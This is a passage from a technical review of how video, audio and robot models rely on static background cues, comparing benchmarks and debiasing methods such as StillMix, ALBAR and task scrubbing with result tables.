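ViFi-CLIP also scored low, at 12.9%, on the Something-Something classes it had trained on, with 16 clips of each. Most of its difficulty with new classes therefore has little to do with their being new.

#### From a punching bag to a person

A new class is often a familiar movement in a new context. *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise a broad action such as "punching" in contexts absent from training. It also tested narrower classes that name the context, such as "punching person (boxing)". The broad label stays the same when the context changes, so only the narrower classes require the model to know new names.

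They made versions of Kinetics-400 and Something-Something for this purpose and added a synthetic dataset of moving objects in which they could control the background. Accuracy on the broad classes typically fell by 20 points or more in new contexts. Results for the narrower classes varied widely between models.

| Model | Kinetics, known classes | Kinetics, new classes | Synthetic, known classes | Synthetic, new classes |
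|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionCLIP | 87.8% | 41.5% | 88.0% | 38.8% |
| ViFi-CLIP | 88.9% | 26.7% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| EZ-CLIP | 83.8% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 24.9% |
| FROSTER | 88.9% | 74.1% | 85.4% | 20.7% |

EZ-CLIP and FROSTER seem to transfer well to new Kinetics classes but do badly on the synthetic classes. Abdullah and colleagues found a likely reason in EZ-CLIP's results. EZ-CLIP scored below 30% on some broad Kinetics actions in new contexts but above 70% on narrower versions of the same actions. Attention maps showed that the model focused more on objects named in the narrower labels, such as a goat or candles. It may have succeeded on these new classes by matching an object to a word, without recognising the movement any better.

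Static cues can thus make a model look better at recognising new actions than it is. A similar effect may explain why larger models did consistently better on the Kinetics version but not on the Something-Something version, where the order of events matters more.

Abdullah and colleagues also replaced the realistic backgrounds in the synthetic dataset with plain ones. All 13 models improved on the broad classes. SlowFast's harmonic mean of accuracy in known and new contexts, for example, rose from 61.5% to 72.7%. They take this as evidence that models rely heavily on background cues. But plain backgrounds also make moving objects easier to see, which could help even a model that had learned no shortcut. Some failures on the synthetic clips involve motion. One model mistook a rising object for a falling one, and another error occurred when one cylinder hid the arrival of a second.

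### Shortcut errors and missing knowledge

Suppose "swinging on something" is absent from training, and a model recognises it in 20% of the test clips. If accuracy is 20% whether or not trees are in view, the trees are probably not the problem, and the model may just be poor at recognising the motion. If accuracy is 35% without trees and 5% with them, and the additional errors are mostly predictions of "climbing tree", a shortcut is the better explanation. Average accuracy over all the clips could be the same in both cases, so it would not distinguish between them.

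Background-swapping tests for known classes place the same performance of an action in another class's setting. None of the video studies of new combinations or classes does this. Abdullah and colleagues keep the label "punching" while changing the context, but people move differently when punching a person than when punching a bag. Zhai and colleagues compare different clips in more and less familiar scenes. Ahn and colleagues can show that a model recognises a verb with other objects, but the model may have inferred the verb from those objects. Their record of the wrong answers is more useful, since errors that name the object's usual verb are harder to explain by missing knowledge alone.

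The cue is easier to change in audio, because researchers can record an event and its background separately and then mix them. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) presents a benchmark of 16,378 such mixtures. In each one, a foreground sound, such as coughing, determines the class, while an unrelated sound, such as church bells or a siren, plays eight decibels quieter in the background. Two people checked the mixtures and discarded those whose background was inaudible or drowned out the foreground.

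The task is few-shot classification, in which the classes are absent from the main training set but the model receives one or five labelled examples of each just before the test. In the matched version, the examples of a class and its test sounds share the same backgrounds. In the other version, the backgrounds differ between the examples and the test sounds, and may also accompany other classes. If the only example of coughing has church bells behind it, a new cough with a siren behind it may resemble the example of another class.

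Abu Ayoub and colleagues test few-shot methods on the same foreground classes with matched and changed backgrounds. A method that recognizes coughing poorly should score lower on both versions, so they use the difference in accuracy to measure reliance on the background. Many methods lost a great deal of accuracy when the backgrounds changed, including those built on large pretrained audio models. Methods with similar accuracy on matched backgrounds sometimes differed considerably in how much they lost.

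This audio result also shows that a misleading background need not be static, since a siren changes over time just as a cough does. The background misleads because it accompanies the labelled examples. When a class has only one example, that example does not show which of the two sounds the label refers to, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other classes.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested the methods on the foreground sounds alone. A video benchmark could similarly test new actions on the blank, matching and conflicting backgrounds that Cho and colleagues used for mimes. Failure on all three would suggest that the model can't recognise the action. If the model named the action correctly on the blank background but named one that suits the background on the conflicting one, it would be able to recognise the action but still be relying on the background.

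## Changed training: what happens when the cue is made less useful

If a static cue causes errors, a model trained to depend on it less should make fewer of those errors on cue-conflicting clips. Training experiments can test this with the same network and test clips, but an improvement alone doesn't confirm the explanation, because almost any extra variety in the training clips can help a model somewhat. The comparison should therefore include generic methods that do not target static cues, such as Mixup, which blends two clips and their labels, and VideoMix, which pastes part of one clip into another.

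### Earlier methods

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced scene-adversarial training for action recognition. An extra classifier predicts the scene from the action model's features. Training updates this classifier as usual but reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the action model, so the model's features change to make the scene harder to predict. The method also discourages confident predictions when the person is hidden. SOAR later used the same kind of gradient reversal for open-set recognition.

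ReBias (2020) trains a model to differ from a second model that can use only the bias. For video, *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) describes this approach as contrasting a 3D network's features with those of a 2D network, which processes single frames. The extra branches in DEAR follow the same idea.

Background-mixing methods change the clips instead. Background Erasing (BE) adds one frame of a clip to all its other frames. ActorCutMix pastes the people from a clip onto other backgrounds, and FAME does the same with the moving regions. These methods make the background a poor predictor of the class but leave foreground cues such as swimsuits in place.

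### StillMix: another clip's frame under the original label

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), who built the SCUBA and SCUFO clips, designed StillMix to weaken static cues anywhere in the picture without having to identify them. It has three steps.

1. An image network learns to predict the action from one random frame of each training clip. It has no access to motion, so it learns which static cues predict which class.
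2. The frames on which this network is most confident go into a bank.
3. During training, some clips are blended with a frame from the bank, repeated to the length of the clip. The blend is λ × (clip) + (1 − λ) × (repeated frame), with λ typically near 0.5, and it keeps the clip's own label.

A clip of someone walking may therefore have a faint golf course over it and still be labeled "walking". Suppose StillMix alters a quarter of the clips in the golf dataset with co-occurrence imbalance, and half of the added frames show a golf course. The two scenes differ in half of the altered clips, and a model that can't tell which scene belongs to the moving person can only guess the action from the scene in those clips. The scene rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 72.5% on the altered clips and to about 89% overall. The scene is still useful, but the rule now makes more than twice as many errors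 in training.

The table shows results for Swin-T on HMDB51, averaged over three training runs. "SDN" is scene-adversarial training. In the last column, the test clips include a motionless person from another class.

| Training method | Original clips | SCUBA (new background) | SCUFO (frozen frame) | Motionless person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% |
| Mixup | 74.6% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 36.6% |
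| VideoMix | 73.3% | 39.4% | 20.4% | 32.7% |
| SDN | 74.7% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 34.9% |
| BE | 74.3% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.1% | 46.8% | 22.1% | 37.0% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 47.4% |

FAME improved accuracy on new backgrounds almost as much as StillMix did, but it also raised accuracy on frozen frames. It seems to have moved some of the model's reliance from the background to the person's appearance. SDN and BE did not help here, although this may be partly because Li and colleagues had to adapt BE, ActorCutMix and FAME from training that uses no labels.

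On Kinetics, StillMix had no clear advantage over Mixup on new backgrounds. With TSM, StillMix scored 40.5% on SCUBA and Mixup 40.8%, and with Swin-T both scored about 44%. StillMix did better on clips with a motionless person, reducing the share in which Swin-T ranked that person's action above the moving person's from 27% to 14%. The best of the other methods reduced it only to 26%. In these errors the model ranks the action suggested by the static cue too high, so the drop is good evidence that it relied on the cue less. But StillMix training had also included clips with an irrelevant still image in them, and a SCUFO clip is one frame repeated.

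#### Changing only the label

The most informative comparison keeps the blended clips but changes their labels. If StillMix works by breaking the link between cue and class, giving the added frame's class a share of the label should undo much of the benefit. For TSM on HMDB51, contrasted accuracy (the share of cases where the model is right on the SCUBA clip and wrong on its frozen version) was 33.1% when the clip kept its own label. It fell to 22.7% when a fifth of the label went to the frame's class, while accuracy on the original clips barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.4%. When the label was divided in the same proportion as the pixels, contrasted accuracy fell to 5.1%. The strange look of the blended clips therefore can't explain the benefit by itself.

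Contrasted accuracy also depended on the strength of the blend, falling from 33.1% to 8.0% when the added frame had an average weight of a quarter instead of a half. The choice of frames mattered much less. Contrasted accuracy was 31.2% with random frames and 29.2% with frames on which the image network was least confident.

### ALBAR: no answer from a repeated frame

ALBAR keeps the ordinary training clips unchanged and adds a motionless version of each, made by repeating one frame. It discourages the model from recognising the action in the motionless version. Fioresi and colleagues expect this to make the model rely on motion, because the two versions differ in little else.

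Let q be the probabilities that the model gives for the motionless clip, and q(y) the probability of the correct class. Three terms join the usual cross-entropy loss on the moving clip:

- Adversarial loss: log q(y). This is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so it falls as the correct class becomes less likely.
- Entropy loss: the sum of q(c) log q(c) over all classes c. It is lowest when every class is equally likely.
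- Gradient penalty: the size of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the motionless clip. It discourages large changes in output when the still picture changes slightly.

On HMDB51, weights of 1, 4 and 10 for the three terms worked best. The entropy loss is needed because the adversarial loss rewards confident wrong answers. The table compares three possible predictions for a four-class task; lower totals are better.

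| Correct class | Other three classes | Adversarial | Entropy | Adversarial + 4 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% each | −1.39 | −1.39 | −6.93 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | −4.61 | −0.17 | −5.28 |
| 0.1% | 33.3% each | −6.91 | −1.11 | −11.33 |

The even prediction scores better under the entropy loss than the confident wrong one. The third prediction scores better still, but a model can produce it only by identifying the correct class from the still frame and then not predicting that class. The gradient penalty limits this behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

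The results for Swin-T on HMDB51 show the effect of the separate terms.

| Added terms | Original clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Motionless person added | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Adversarial | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 42.3% |
| Entropy | 71.6% | 46.0% | 3.0% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.1% | 41.1% | 14.7% | 35.2% | 29.2% |
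| Adversarial and entropy | 72.2% | 46.8% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| All three | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 48.1% | 53.2% |

The adversarial loss alone raised contrasted accuracy by more than 14 points, but the model did worse on every clip that contained motion. Its contrasted accuracy rose only because it never gave the right answer for a frozen frame. Fioresi and colleagues explain that it had learned the static cues and then chose a wrong class. The full method may still do this to some extent, since it scored 0.4% on SCUFO when the repeated frames were chosen at random, and guessing among 51 classes would give about 2%. However, a model that gave one default answer to most frozen clips could also score below 2%.

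The full ALBAR method led StillMix by about 13 points in contrasted accuracy, but by only 1.7 points on SCUBA and 0.8 with the motionless person. It also lost 1.1 points on the original clips, where StillMix gained 0.9.

A model could satisfy all three terms and still use the shortcut by giving every class equal probability when nothing moves and otherwise classifying by the background as before. SCUFO would not reveal this rule because its clips are also static. SCUBA would reveal it, and on Kinetics ALBAR raised SCUBA accuracy only from 43.0% to 44.8%, while reducing SCUFO accuracy from 20.3% to 0.1%. The larger SCUBA gain on HMDB51 suggests that the model sometimes learns more than this rule.

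#### A leak in the test clips

Fioresi and colleagues also found a fault in the UCF101 version of SCUBA. Its makers had cut out people with rectangular boxes, which kept some of the original background, such as the snow around a skier. With tighter outlines, a conventionally trained Swin-T scored 18.8%, compared with 42.3% for Li and colleagues' model on the old SCUBA clips. The two models were trained separately but had similar accuracy on the original UCF101 clips, so the leftover background had probably raised the earlier score a great deal. The correction also put ALBAR ahead of StillMix in contrasted accuracy, by 26.2% to 24.4%. StillMix had led by 54.9% to 47.9% on the old clips.

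### Separating static from dynamic features

In September 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed training two networks, or streams, side by side. The main stream is a TimeSformer that receives the normal clip. The other stream can use only static information. In one version, it is an image network that averages its features over the frames. In the other, it is a second TimeSformer that receives frames in shuffled order or one repeated frame.

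Both streams learn to classify the action, but an extra loss pushes the main stream's features to be statistically independent of the static stream's. This loss uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when pairs of clips with similar features in one stream also tend to have similar features in the other. The main stream is trained to lower HSIC and the static stream to raise it, so the static stream keeps capturing whatever static information remains in the main one. Some versions add scene-adversarial training, either from the start or halfway through.

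The table shows results on 32 Kinetics classes that people found hard to recognise from shuffled frames. The last two columns are for HAT clips with swapped backgrounds.

| Static stream | Scene loss | Ordinary accuracy | Names the person's action | Names the background's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.9% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
| Image network | None | 76.8% | 16.1% | 33.7% |
| Image network | From the start | 75.0% | 15.3% | 29.9% |
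| Image network | From halfway | 78.0% | 14.4% | 31.8% |
| Altered frame order | None | 74.5% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| Altered frame order | From the start | 69.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Altered frame order | From halfway | 73.9% | 14.6% | 29.4% |

Every version named the person's action more often and the background's class less often, as we would expect if the background had been causing errors. But every version also lost ordinary accuracy, by 2.9 to 11.4 points, on classes chosen because they need motion. The versions with the lowest ordinary accuracy also tended to have the lowest background error, so part of the drop in background error may come from the models becoming worse at recognising any class, including the background's.

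The results were better on Kobayashi and colleagues' subset of 13 UCF101 classes that call for motion evidence. On this subset, the version with altered frame order and no scene loss raised ordinary accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8% and accuracy on the person's action from 23.6% to 33.7%. They write that accuracy improved on this subset, but it did so in only two of their six versions.

Making the features more independent also did not always reduce static bias. On the Kinetics classes, the version with the lowest HSIC value still kept more of its accuracy on clips without people than most other versions did. One reason may be that HSIC is hard to estimate from the 13 to 17 clips in each training batch.

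### Small gains on real videos of rare scenes

Testing on ARAS, the set of real videos of Kinetics actions in rare scenes, avoids the problem of training on something that resembles the test. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for three networks.

| Training method | TSM | SlowFast | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 50.1% | 60.2% |
| Mixup | 58.1% | 50.6% | 59.6% |
| VideoMix | 56.6% | 47.4% | 61.0% |
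| SDN | 55.1% | 48.8% | 60.3% |
| BE | 57.5% | 50.9% | 59.8% |
| ActorCutMix | 57.1% | 51.4% | 61.2% |
| FAME | 57.5% | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 59.7% | 51.4% | 62.5% |

StillMix added 1.8, 1.3 and 2.3 points. With TSM, all four older methods for reducing static bias did worse than ordinary training. StillMix added only 0.4 points for UniFormerV2, which already scored 82.0%. In Fioresi and colleagues' experiments with Swin-T, StillMix added 1.6 points, ALBAR added 2.2, and the two together added 2.6.

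ARAS has 1,038 videos, so StillMix's gains on the three networks amount to roughly 13 to 24 more videos classified correctly. Each Kinetics model was trained only once, but all three networks improved, so the gains are probably not just chance. Most of the problem remains, however. StillMix recovered only about a sixth of the accuracy that Swin-T loses on ARAS.

One explanation is that the methods are too weak. After training with StillMix, Swin-T still favored the motionless person's action in 14% of clips. ALBAR nearly eliminated correct answers from frozen frames but gained little more on ARAS. It may have partly taught the model to detect a lack of motion, in which case the background shortcut may remain largely intact in moving clips.

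Other static cues may also matter, since someone playing the violin in a rare place still holds a violin. Training the model to rely less on static cues could remove some errors caused by the place but add others because the model also relies less on the object. A small net gain could then result from two larger, opposite changes.

Finally, the shortcut may cause only part of the drop on ARAS. Rare scenes can have poor lighting, odd camera angles and unusual movements, which would make the clips harder even for a model with no static bias. I give this explanation considerable weight because such different methods all recovered so little. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the drop the shortcut causes, so it would help to count how often the model wrongly predicts a class that usually occurs in the scene, before and after the change in training. If StillMix halved those errors but raised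 accuracy by only two points, most of the other errors would need a different explanation.

### Captions that differ only in the verb

A temporal vision-language model usually learns to match each clip to its own caption rather than to the captions of other clips. Most of those other captions mention different objects, so the model only has to recognise an egg to choose "crack the egg" over "slice the onion".

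*InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the object a less useful cue by changing the wrong captions used in training. For cooking videos with automatic transcripts, a language model writes wrong captions that keep the object but change the verb, such as "whisk the egg". An egg in the picture then fits the right and wrong captions equally well. Other wrong captions reverse the order of two steps. The method also trains the model to align the video with a sequence of verbs and to fill in missing verbs, and it adds a module that extracts information about the action from the video features.

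In their benchmark, InstrAct Bench, a model must pick the real caption over nine with other verbs, so guessing gives 10%. The best existing model scored 18.4%. A version of their own model scored 28.1%. It had trained on captions with reversed steps but not on captions with changed verbs, so it was not trained directly on the test's task.

The score rose much further when training included both kinds of wrong caption. Adding these captions alone raised ViCLIP from 14.7% to 40.7%, and the full method raised it to 45.1%. Another model, CLIP4Clip, reached 44.7% with the added captions alone and 43.3% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the object uninformative, not from the new architecture. However, a model could learn to spot captions that a language model has altered, perhaps because the verb and the object make an unlikely pair. Running the test without the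 video would show how much this contributes to the score.

A retrieval test with only real captions avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues grouped 16,326 clips by their main object and had models match clips and captions within each group. Their model ranked the right match first 34.5% of the time, compared with 30.7% for VideoPrism, the best of the others. The gain is much smaller, as on ARAS. VideoPrism also had not been trained on Yang and colleagues' filtered captions.

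### Robots with a perfectly misleading cue

The largest effects come from robot policies trained on data in which the cue and the task always went together. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated Xing and colleagues' viewpoint experiment with two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. They then paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint and recorded how often the robot attempted the task filmed from that viewpoint in training.

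Their remedy, task scrubbing, is much like scene-adversarial training, except that the extra classifier is trained to predict the task, rather than the scene, from the visual features. The written instruction then becomes the more reliable source of information about the task. In the table, arrows go from results with ordinary training to results with scrubbing, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Success, crossed pairs | Attempts the view's usual task | Success, training pairs |
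|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

π₀ had followed the cue in nearly all of its failures, and scrubbing eliminated those failures without meaningfully reducing performance on the training pairs. This is strong evidence that the shortcut caused them. But success on the new pairs rose only to 48%, so the policy also had other problems with them. One of the three π₀.₅ runs still followed the cue in about 90% of trials after scrubbing.

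SmolVLA is an exception because it never followed the cue, even with ordinary training. Scrubbing still raised its success on crossed pairs by 63 points, so scrubbing must also help in some other way, perhaps by making a policy less sensitive to an unfamiliar view. A higher success rate alone therefore does not show that scrubbing removed a shortcut.

New classifiers trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so the cue had not been erased. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the features had kept changing during training, which made them a less reliable guide than the instruction. They also tried penalising attention to the image directly, but π₀ still followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials, so a policy can give an image little attention and still act on it.

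In an experiment with a physical robot, a blue towel and the cup's colour indicated the task during training. SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in all 40 crossed trials before scrubbing and in none afterwards. These experiments involve only two tasks at a time. The researchers also chose the scrubbing strength partly by its results on crossed pairs, so scrubbing may work less well where such tests aren't available.

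#### Guiding attention with masks

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) guides the policy towards the relevant parts of the image instead. People marked the robot and the objects needed for each task in a set of recordings, and a small network learned to predict these regions as masks. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises the difference between the policy's attention and the mask. If the gradient of this loss conflicts with learning the movements, the method removes the conflicting part. The finished policy runs without masks.

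Across eight simulated tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded in an average of 83% of trials in familiar scenes and 41% when three to five unrelated objects lay on the table. With the masks, the averages were 88% and 71%. Across five tasks with a real robot, the average success rate in altered scenes rose from 27% to 53%.

These results show large improvements in robustness but are weaker evidence about shortcuts. The added objects were not linked to another task in training, so the policies may have failed because the scene was cluttered or new. Sun and colleagues also report that attention matched human-drawn masks far better after training, but the extra loss directly rewards this match. A crossed test like the one for task scrubbing would show whether the masks also stop a policy from following a cue it has learned.

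### The case for keeping the context

Methods that suppress static cues can remove useful evidence along with misleading evidence. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that ALBAR assumes no static information is useful. When the share of Kinetics clips altered by StillMix rose from 25% to 75%, TSM's ordinary accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.2%. On HMDB51, where single frames predict the class less well, the same increase raised accuracy from 53.9% to 54.3%.

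DEVIAS, which Bae, Ahn and colleagues presented in 2024, represents the action and the scene separately instead of discarding the scene. In the golf example, a system with separate estimates could use the scene as evidence in ordinary clips and ignore it for the camera fixed above the course, whereas a model that discards the scene couldn't use it even in the ordinary clips.

The strongest reply is that separating scene from action does not determine how much weight each should have. If a final classifier learns from the same imbalanced data, it will again learn that the scene predicts the class. Zhou and colleagues' two-branch models received a clean view of the person and still predicted the background's class almost as often as before. Someone has to set the right weight, using either knowledge of where the model will be used or clips that show actions outside their usual scenes.

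Separating the action from the scene can also fail. Kobayashi and colleagues object that DEVIAS relies on estimated outlines of people, which makes it much like masking the background. Clothing would then be grouped with the action, and a violin might be grouped with either the action or the scene. Still, keeping the scene seems the better choice when a system must work in several known settings and its designers can set the weight for each. For a model that will be used in unfamiliar scenes, it may be reasonable to accept a small loss of ordinary accuracy to reduce its reliance on the scene.

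### Collecting cue-conflicting clips

All these methods are meant to compensate for clips missing from the training set. Researchers can also film or find those clips. The golf dataset shows why adding them differs from enlarging the dataset in the usual way.

| Training set | Golf, on course | Golf, elsewhere | Walking, on course | Walking, elsewhere | Accuracy of the scene rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
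| Original 1,000 clips | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| 900 more from the same source | 902 | 48 | 48 | 902 | 95% |
| 900 cue-conflicting clips added | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 | 50% |

More clips from the same source would add exceptions and clips that support the scene rule in the same proportion as before, so by Sagawa and colleagues' argument, a large network may still memorise the exceptions and keep the rule. The 900 conflicting clips remove the scene's advantage altogether. Even 100 of them would lower the scene rule's accuracy to 86% and triple the number of exceptions.

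Larger datasets can help when they add the missing variety. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on Kinetics improved accuracy on new backgrounds for the smaller datasets, and they suggest that static cues are reasonably balanced in a dataset that large. Pretraining probably also teaches better motion features, so the improvement can't be credited to balance alone. In Xing and colleagues' robot experiments, variety alone was not enough, since ten viewpoints did not help when each belonged to only one task.

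Filmed clips have correct lighting and shadows, and people move as they really would in that place. With blended clips, a model can learn to recognise a pasted outline or a motionless layer. But researchers who film clips have to know which cue to vary, and some combinations are rare or expensive to film. StillMix doesn't require them to identify the cue. For filming, an error search such as TROVE could identify it, for example by suggesting clips of people swinging near trees. Training one model on those clips and another on an equal number of ordinary swinging clips would show whether the missing combination matters or just the extra examples of swinging.
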